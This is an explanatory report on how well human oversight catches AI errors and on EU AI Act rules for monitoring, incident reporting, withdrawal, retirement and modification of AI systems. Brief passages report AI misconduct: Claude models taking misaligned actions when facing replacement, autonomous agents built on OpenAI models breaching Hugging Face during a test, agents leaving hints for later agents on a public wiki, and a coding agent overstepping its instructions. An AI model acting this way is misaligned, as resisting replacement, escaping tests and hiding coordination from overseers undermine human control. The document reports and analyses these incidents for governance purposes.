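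Researchers hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier, a separate AI model that checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

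The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier let through. Both missed 110. On these figures, the classifier and testers together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It sells the agent, and it published the figures to explain why it was making automated approval the default, which lets the agent work longer without interruption. The testers also were not risking their own code, and might have been more careful with a database they were responsible for.

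Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions using the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious about replacing people. In a set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. The company conceded that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The August experiment suggests that few people check that carefully, at least when they face a long series of routine prompts.

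### Doctors, hotline screeners and judges

Doctors have more training and usually more at stake, but they miss many errors too. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to fix each error adequately, so the detection rate was roughly a quarter to a third. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians noticed omissions about as often as false statements.

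Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
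|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study shows how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, but not how often they follow wrong advice in hospitals, where a working product might make fewer mistakes.

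Oversight has worked better in some public services. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research on a child welfare hotline where an algorithm gave screeners a risk score for each case. The screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They presumably had other information about the family, whereas a hiring manager who sees only a fit score has much less to go on.

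The same paper cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova that found the opposite, with human monitors less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Evidence from courts is also mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithmic advice, reports that judges often override the recommendations, but only some judges do better than the algorithm. Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's age, employment, marital status and race helped predict when judges would depart from the advice in sentencing, so some overrides may add bias.

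### Why people miss errors

Automation bias, the best-known cause of missed errors, can change how people look for evidence as well as what they conclude. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 aviation study in which flight crews cross-checked less when automation was present. A radiologist who sees a suggested rating first may likewise stop looking once she finds evidence that fits it.

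Errors are also rare in most working systems. The overseer may see hundreds of good outputs before a bad one, and each good output gives her more reason to trust the next. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies install automatic control because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The EDPS quotes her conclusion that the monitor has "an impossible task". This conclusion is a little too strong for the hiring tool, where a manager can hear that a recording is crackly, but it fits systems whose calculations nobody can check in real time.

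Human overseers catch even fewer errors when they are fatigued. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's performance didn't change. Many users turn the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Time pressure and paperwork can also make overseers more likely to agree with an AI system, because disagreeing can take longer. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a decision-support tool for public-sector caseworkers. A member of staff said that caseworkers might feel pressed for time and might have to write a justification, for quality assurance staff to check, whenever they disagreed with the tool.

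Overseers may also lack the information they need. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check. In *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) warn that front-desk advisers may lack the information to apply their board's values. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, which makes it hard to improve.

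The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, which concern the technology, how people interact with it and how people behave. They include the assumptions that a system will hand over control in unusual cases, that operators will know what to do when it does, and that having the system explain itself will improve oversight. An explanation can make a bad recommendation more persuasive. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with recommendations from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, readable explanation.

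### When a reviewer adds errors

Another of the twelve assumptions is that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The combination beat the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain, but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two was better alone.

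The averages combine very different results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own. One set of experiments included two tasks on which the AI was equally accurate, at 73%. People sorting pictures of birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, so human involvement raised the error rate from the AI's 27% to 31%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

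Newer AI hasn't removed the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the pattern matches their earlier results.

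Some arithmetic shows why this happens. Suppose the hiring tool sorts 1,000 applicants into "interview" and "reject", and a manager reviews every result. Three rates determine how many errors remain:

- *e* is the tool's error rate.
- *d* is the detection rate, the share of wrong results that she corrects.
- *w* is the wrongful override rate, the share of correct results that she changes to wrong ones.

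After her review, the error rate is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. The first term is the tool's errors that she missed, and the second is the errors she added. She lowers the error rate only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*.

| Tool's errors per 1,000 | Detection rate | Wrongful override rate | Errors she fixes | Errors she adds | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 2% | 30 | 18 | 88 |
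| 100 | 30% | 5% | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 20 | 30% | 2% | 6 | 20 | 34 |
| 20 | 70% | 0.5% | 14 | 5 | 11 |

In the first row, the manager catches fewer than a third of the errors, about the same share as Biro's physicians did, and still helps. In the third row, she is as good as before, but the software company has improved the tool. It now makes so few errors that she introduces more than she corrects. To break even, she would have to wrongly override no more than about 0.6% of the better tool's correct results, compared with about 3.3% for the worse one.

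The same formula applies to the mammogram study. The simulated AI made 12 errors in the last 40 cases. At the rates in the earlier table, inexperienced radiologists who saw its suggestions would make about 15 errors in 40 cases, and very experienced ones would make between 11 and 12. On accuracy alone, the very experienced radiologists barely improved on the AI, and the inexperienced ones did worse.

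The formula weights all errors equally, but often they aren't equally bad. Suppose one in 1,000 of a coding agent's commands is dangerous. In Anthropic's earlier post, the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. At those rates, in every 10,000 commands it would block about eight dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. That is worthwhile if the agent only has to retry once after a harmless block, while a dangerous command could delete a customer database. In hiring, both kinds of error harm applicants. Someone whom the tool rated well but the manager wrongly rejects loses an interview, just as someone with a garbled transcript does.

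### Oversight as a reason to adopt flawed systems

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that oversight rules can do harm even when the reviewer adds no errors. Green thinks the evidence doesn't support the premise that people can oversee algorithms effectively, so the rules give governments a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed risk score it might otherwise have rejected, because an official will check each case. When the score causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official, whether or not she is legally liable.

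Green wants to replace this with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. An employment office would struggle to pass the first stage with something like the generic AI from the Joint Research Centre's experiment, since the best available evidence is that staff would carry the AI's discrimination into their own decisions.

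Asking for evidence in advance seems right, and would cost little compared with a scandal on the scale of Robodebt. But the proposal covers only governments, so it wouldn't apply to the retailer. The hotline screeners also show that some people can recognise a bad score. Whether oversight works will therefore vary from one system to another, and a general finding that it fails wouldn't settle whether to use a particular tool.

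Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, similarly criticize the phrase "human in the loop", comparing it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. The phrase made sense for remotely operated machines, where a person received information from sensors and sent instructions back to the machine. They argue that a system that scores loan applicants has no comparable loop, and that the phrase conceals what the person can see, when she can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference.

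The test they propose matters more than their objection to the metaphor. They suggest that when a company says there is a human in the loop, people should ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. Most of the systems in this section would do poorly on this test. Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight, but they also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

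Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI, including the White House's National Policy Framework and new state legislation.

### What could improve detection

Supporters of human oversight can reply that most of these experiments tested people in poorly designed jobs. If someone misses errors while approving hundreds of near-identical prompts, that doesn't show that people can't oversee AI.

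Anthropic's own data give this reply some support. Users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Plans are more open to disagreement, which must explain part of the gap, but the gap also suggests that people engage more when they have a real choice to make at a point where their opinion matters. The retailer might therefore ask the manager to approve the selection criteria and examine borderline cases rather than confirm every rejection.

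In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, which had made no significant difference in their 2024 analysis. These are correlations across very different experiments, so they don't show that dividing the work or adding explanations caused the improvement.

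AI can also assist the reviewer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 6%, and they spent over 25% less time on each legal requirement. They were checking court filings rather than another AI's decisions, so the result doesn't directly apply to overseeing AI, but a similar assistant could show a hiring manager the passages of audio where a transcript is probably wrong.

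There is fairly strong evidence that expertise helps overseers catch errors. Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones. In a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee doctors, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, although the sample was very small. But expertise in radiology takes years to acquire, so these results don't show that an afternoon's course on automation bias would help. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the warning had no visible effect on how often people followed the AI.

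*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several changes to the reviewer's routine. The system can collect her judgement before showing its output, and present a range instead of a single number. It can require a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which would remove the incentive that may affect Avola's caseworkers. Auditors can then check a sample of her agreements for rubber-stamping. Each change addresses a known cause of error, but they take time, and an organisation should test them before relying on them.

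The EDPS checklist suggests tracking how often operators detect errors and override outputs, limiting each person's workload per shift, and rotating people between tasks. It also recommends testing operators' decisions without the system and regularly planting errors where this is safe, much like AESIA's forced-error mode. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), EU Policy Lab's summary of the Joint Research Centre's study, recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

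Planted errors measure only the detection rate. A manager could score perfectly by rejecting everything the tool proposes, so the retailer would also need to mix in results it knows are correct and count how many she changes. With both rates and an estimate of the tool's error rate, the retailer could work out whether her review helps. It would have to repeat the test after each significant update, because a new transcription model could change all three rates.

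## Monitoring, withdrawal and retirement

A manager who reviews applicants one at a time is unlikely to notice that the hiring tool has become slightly worse over a year. The AI Act relies on automatic logs, the provider's post-release monitoring plan, and reports from deployers to catch such problems. If these reveal a serious fault, the provider has to repair the system or take it out of use, and a national authority can force the provider to do so.

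According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the chapter on monitoring and incident reports has applied since 2 August 2026, because legislators didn't postpone it. But these duties concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems don't start until 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring. Until then, the duties seem to apply to no systems.

### Logs and the provider's monitoring plan

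Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. For remote biometric identification, the Act sets minimum contents for the logs, including the times of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match. It leaves the contents fairly open for other systems.

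A useful log for the hiring tool would record the version of each module, the audio quality, the score and the manager's decision. Without the version number, an investigator couldn't tell whether a garbled transcript came from the old transcription model or from the one that replaced it overnight.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the tool runs on the software company's servers, the company probably controls most of the logs. A rejected applicant may take longer than six months to suspect that anything went wrong.

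Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that the system still meets the legal requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must also cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. Much of the data has to come from deployers, who must monitor the system and pass on relevant information.

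The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template, which leaves providers of hiring tools three months to use it.

Spain's AI agency has published a guide to these plans. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, the guide describes software that collects and records indicators of how a system is working, displays them to the people in charge and sends an alert when they change. It also recommends periodic accuracy tests and warns that ageing training data can cause performance problems even if nobody has changed the system.

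### How a tool gets worse without changing

The hiring tool learned from 1,000 past applicants, and its scores are most reliable for people who resemble them. If the applicants change, the same model with the same passing score can start making more mistakes or different ones, which engineers call performance drift.

Suppose the retailer rejects everyone who scores below 60. When the audio is clear, the tool passes 85% of suitable applicants and 15% of unsuitable ones. When the audio is poor, garbled transcripts lower the scores, and the tool passes only 50% of suitable applicants and 5% of unsuitable ones. In the first year, most people record their answers on a laptop at home. In the second, the retailer advertises on a phone app, and half of the applicants record on a phone in a noisy place. In both years 1,000 people apply, and 40% of each group are suitable.

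| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with clear audio | 900 | 500 |
| Applicants with poor audio | 100 | 500 |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 74 of 400 | 130 of 400 |
| Unsuitable applicants passed | 84 of 600 | 60 of 600 |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 81% |
| Share of passed applicants who are suitable | 80% | 82% |

The tool now rejects about a third of suitable applicants, up from less than a fifth, but its overall accuracy has barely changed. The last row is the most misleading. The retailer meets only the applicants who pass, and they are slightly better than last year's, so to the retailer the tool seems to have improved.

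The technician who watches the dashboard is best placed to notice the problem, because she can see the share of applicants who pass fall from 41% to 33% and the share with poor audio rise from 10% to 50%. She doesn't need to know which applicants were suitable to see these changes. A compliance officer might eventually hear about the problem if enough people complained.

A lower pass rate could also mean that the new applicants are weaker. Someone has to listen to a sample of rejected applicants to find out. In the second year, about 26 of every 100 rejected applicants with poor audio would be suitable, compared with about 11 of every 100 with clear audio. The software company could spot the pattern earlier by comparing data from several customers, but only if they share it.

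Medical device recalls provide some evidence of how often AI products need correcting after release. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. They linked 60, or about 6%, to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause.

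An American recall can be a software fix, so hospitals did not necessarily send the 60 products back. The figures also count recalls, not cases of drift. Drift would usually take longer to appear, so the early timing suggests that many of the faults were present at release and that better testing might have caught them.

### Serious incidents and their deadlines

A provider must report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The last of these matters most for the software company, because its hiring tool is unlikely to cause a death but could discriminate.

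Article 73 requires providers to report an incident as soon as they establish that the system caused it, or was reasonably likely to have caused it. It also sets deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Article 55 imposes a separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for that duty.

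| What happened | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement" involving a high-risk system. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Developers of general-purpose models must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

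Drift is hard to fit into this scheme because it doesn't happen on a particular day. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* summarises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which treats a significant drop in accuracy as a possible incident or malfunction. The three-point drop in the example above may not be significant, but if most of the people with poor audio were also non-native speakers, the result could be unlawful discrimination. The 15 days would start only when somebody realised this, so a company that never checked would not miss the deadline, but it would be breaching its duty to monitor.

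After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A software company that wants to patch the transcription model overnight should therefore notify the authority first and keep a copy of the faulty version. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidance for assuming that each incident involves one system and one event. They point to Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit agreement. No single system had failed, so it's unclear who would have reported it. Their criticism seems right, and this could be fixed in the guidance without changing the law,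 since Article 72 already requires providers to look at interactions between systems.

### Reports from general-purpose model developers

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting schemes and finds that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained its powers to enforce the EU duty.

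On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents built on two of its models, which had acted unexpectedly during an internal test, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

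The worry arises at least partly because the definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. If agents escaped from a test and engineers caught them before they did any damage, the company would apparently not have to report the escape, although regulators would surely want to know about it.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI filed no formal report about a different incident, known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

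OpenAI did file a report in a third case. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report but wouldn't say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the company's monitoring detected the problem.

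### Correction, withdrawal and recall

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

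If a tool may present such a risk, the retailer must suspend it and notify the supplier and the authority, even if its staff are following the instructions. It may well have to do this before anyone knows the cause.

A software company can easily switch off a tool it hosts, but it needs customers' cooperation to withdraw copies installed on their own servers. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, has no practical way to recall downloaded copies.

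Article 79 sets out what happens if the provider doesn't act. A national market surveillance authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the provider still doesn't do enough, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Other countries' authorities and the Commission then have three months to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate steps in their own markets.

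The authority can examine the provider's documentation and training data. It can demand source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. Under Article 82, it can also order measures against a system that meets every requirement but still poses a risk. This power matters for systems that drift, since a tool can pass its conformity assessment and cause harm two years later.

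For some systems, the AI Office replaces the national authority. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and a hiring tool based on it, the AI Office supervises the tool and receives its incident reports. The national authority normally keeps these roles when a company builds its tool on someone else's model.

### Retiring a system

Most systems go out of use because something newer or cheaper replaces them. The AI Act has no separate article on retirement, but the instructions for use must give the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs, so the retailer can plan when to retire it.

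The first step in retiring a model is deciding to withdraw it. Companies that sell access to models usually do so because of cost. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

Customers then have to change models, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page advises them to switch their code to the recommended replacement as soon as possible. The code change may be small, but the hiring tool's passing score of 60 might mean something different with the new model. The software company would have to repeat its accuracy tests and rewrite its warnings to hiring managers, and it might also have to treat the updated tool as a new system under the law. Someone also has to find any other programs that depend on the tool, such as the one that sends rejection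 emails, before the old model is switched off.

Anthropic has made unusually extensive plans for what happens to its models when they are retired. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) acknowledges that retiring a model has downsides even when the new one is better. It also describes a safety risk, since some Claude models in tests took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists.

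Anthropic also interviews each model about its retirement. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The value of the interviews depends partly on whether models have interests of their own, which is very uncertain. Keeping a retired model's weights is easier to defend, since researchers can return to the model and an investigator could test it again.

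OpenAI's list of deprecations for developers also gives shutdown dates and recommended replacements, but it includes no similar promise about weights. In August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without advance notice. Many users had grown attached to the older model and complained. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

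On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Fifteen days is enough time to export some conversations, but a retailer that had to retest a hiring tool would need far longer.

### What records survive

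Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation, quality management records and declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The period doesn't start at retirement. If the software company released the tool in 2028 and the retailer used it until 2037, the company could discard the papers in 2038, a year after the last rejection. (Product liability claims have a ten-year limit of their own.)

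The logs can disappear much sooner, and Article 18 doesn't list the model's weights. Three years after a rejection, an applicant's lawyer might find a full description of how the company tested the tool, but no record of the applicant's score and no working copy to run the interview through again. Data protection law complicates this, because companies shouldn't keep recordings of rejected applicants indefinitely just in case one sues. A sensible compromise might be to keep one copy of each released version of the tool, which raises fewer privacy problems, and to save individual recordings only when someone complains.

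### Models that regulators order deleted

Regulators sometimes require a company to delete a model. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and kept the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* describes a 2021 settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the company to delete its users' material and the models and algorithms built with that material. The FTC had made a similar demand in an earlier case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users.

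The reasoning is that a model keeps what it learned from the data, so if Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept most of the benefit of taking them. In *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*, Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues took the decision as a sign that regulators would be willing to have flawed models scrapped entirely.

The FTC has since become more reluctant to order deletions of data and algorithms. Commissioner Mark Meador said in 2026 that people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures", although no option had been ruled out, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. Krawiec's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* reports that the agency also reopened an older case against Rytr, an AI company, and set aside its order in December 2025, partly because it considered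 the order too burdensome.

Deleting a model makes the most sense when the company obtained its data unlawfully and can feasibly retrain without it. Deletion is a poor response to a tool that merely works badly, because correcting or disabling the tool would protect people just as well. Deletion also destroys evidence that injured people may need. The EU's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to retain data and documents. A regulator planning a deletion order could first have an independent expert examine the model or hold a sealed copy for pending claims.

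### When the provider closes first

Suppose the software company goes bankrupt while 40 retailers are still using its hiring tool. If the tool runs on the company's servers, it may stop working when the hosting bill goes unpaid. If the retailers have their own copies, the tool keeps producing scores, but nobody is monitoring it across customers or repairing the transcription module.

The AI Act deals with parts of this. Each member state must decide how the company's documentation stays available to the authorities for the rest of the ten years, so arrangements may differ between countries. A retailer that discovers a serious incident and can't reach the provider must report it itself. An authority can also give orders to other businesses in the chain, including deployers, and could tell the retailers to stop using the tool.

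But the Act doesn't say who takes over the monitoring plan, and it doesn't expressly require the retailers to stop using the tool when its provider has gone. They could argue that they are still following the instructions for use, though this argument would weaken once the tool missed the maintenance that the instructions call for or passed its expected lifetime. It's also unclear who should pay for a recall when the company has no money left. Applicants harmed by a fault that an update would have fixed face a related problem, since a claim against an insolvent manufacturer may be worth very little.

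A buyer might acquire the model from the bankrupt company and keep supporting it, but the Act doesn't oblige anyone to. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights doesn't cover this situation either, because it guarantees preservation only for as long as Anthropic exists. For now, retailers mostly have to protect themselves by contract, for example with an escrow agreement, under which a third party holds the code, the weights and the test data and releases them if the supplier fails. They would still need engineers who could run the tool, and a small retailer would probably do better to switch it off and go back to reading applications.

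## When an updated system counts as a new one

Under both the AI Act and EU product liability law, a system counts as new after a "substantial modification". A hiring tool usually changes many times while it is in use. The software company may update it every month, and the retailer may adjust the settings whenever it advertises a different job. A new legal assessment after every bug fix would be pointless, but if no change ever required one, a company could assess a simple tool and gradually turn it into something quite different.

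### The test in Article 3(23)

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The size of a change therefore does not by itself determine whether the updated system counts as new. If the software company planned to replace its transcription model every year and assessed how it would do so, the replacement may not create a new system, whereas a retailer that uses the tool for a new purpose may create one without changing any code.

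The word "affect" is awkward because an update can affect compliance without making it worse. Suppose an unplanned update halves the transcription errors for non-native speakers. Accuracy is one of the requirements, so even this improvement arguably affects compliance. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, traces the concept of substantial modification to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general guide to EU product rules. Under the Blue Guide, the test is whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. If the AI Act were read the same way, most improvements wouldn't count as substantial modifications, which seems sensible, but the Blue Guide isn't binding.

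A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), even if the current deployer keeps using the system and nobody resells it. The provider may not have to repeat every test, because the Blue Guide's approach doesn't require retesting aspects of the product that the modification didn't affect.

Article 43(4) also makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. For example, the scoring module might adjust itself every week in response to hiring managers' feedback. The software company could document that accuracy must stay above 80% and that the pass rates of native and non-native speakers may differ by at most three percentage points. The exception no longer applies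 if the module's learning takes it past either limit, so someone has to keep measuring both figures.

The exception covers only systems that learn, but providers of other systems can get much the same result by planning an update in the initial assessment. The update then doesn't meet the first condition in Article 3(23).

### How a customer becomes the provider

The software company remains the provider when it modifies its own tool. If someone else makes the change, Article 25 can transfer the role. A deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

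- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

This is a heavy burden for a retailer, which would need its own technical documentation, quality management system, monitoring plan and conformity assessment for a model it didn't train. The software company would no longer be the provider of that system, although it would still be responsible for the copies its other customers use.

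The original provider has to help, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that legislators made this duty more specific in 2026. Where relevant, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The retailer could therefore expect to learn about the garbled transcripts before signing its own declaration of conformity.

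An original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This opt-out seems useless to a company selling a hiring tool, which is already high-risk, but it matters for companies that sell chatbots. Schnurr notes that Article 25(4), which requires suppliers to agree in writing how they will help the provider of a high-risk system, has no matching opt-out. So a chatbot company that forbids high-risk uses might still owe help to a customer that builds the chatbot into a recruitment product.

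Schnurr also finds no direct duty requiring the modifier to tell the original provider about the change. The software company could keep sending the retailer updates it had tested on a version the retailer no longer runs.

### Five changes to a recruitment tool

Schnurr tests these rules on the example of a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the system for ranking candidates against a competency profile for entry-level retail jobs. In the main example, the retailer's human resources department starts using it to evaluate existing staff for promotion. The department also feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr also describes four variants, each with smaller changes than the main example.

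| Change | Who makes it | Substantial modification? | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis | Retailer | Very likely | Little, unless the vendor's assessment anticipated it |
| Using the system for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | Possibly | How far a purpose can widen within one listed use |
| Retraining on the latest 12 months of applications | Retailer | Probably not, if the vendor planned for it | How large a shift between groups of applicants matters |
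| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off | Retailer, through the vendor's settings | Probably not, within the range the vendor assessed | Whether offering a setting means having assessed it |
| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model | Vendor | Likely, if unplanned and accuracy changes significantly | Whether a plan can cover a model that doesn't exist yet |

The main example is the easiest to classify because Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment and promotion decisions as separate high-risk uses, and Schnurr thinks it is safe to assume that moving from one listed use to another is a substantial modification. The new data and the video feature could each also alter the system's performance. The retailer would become the provider unless the vendor had anticipated all these changes.

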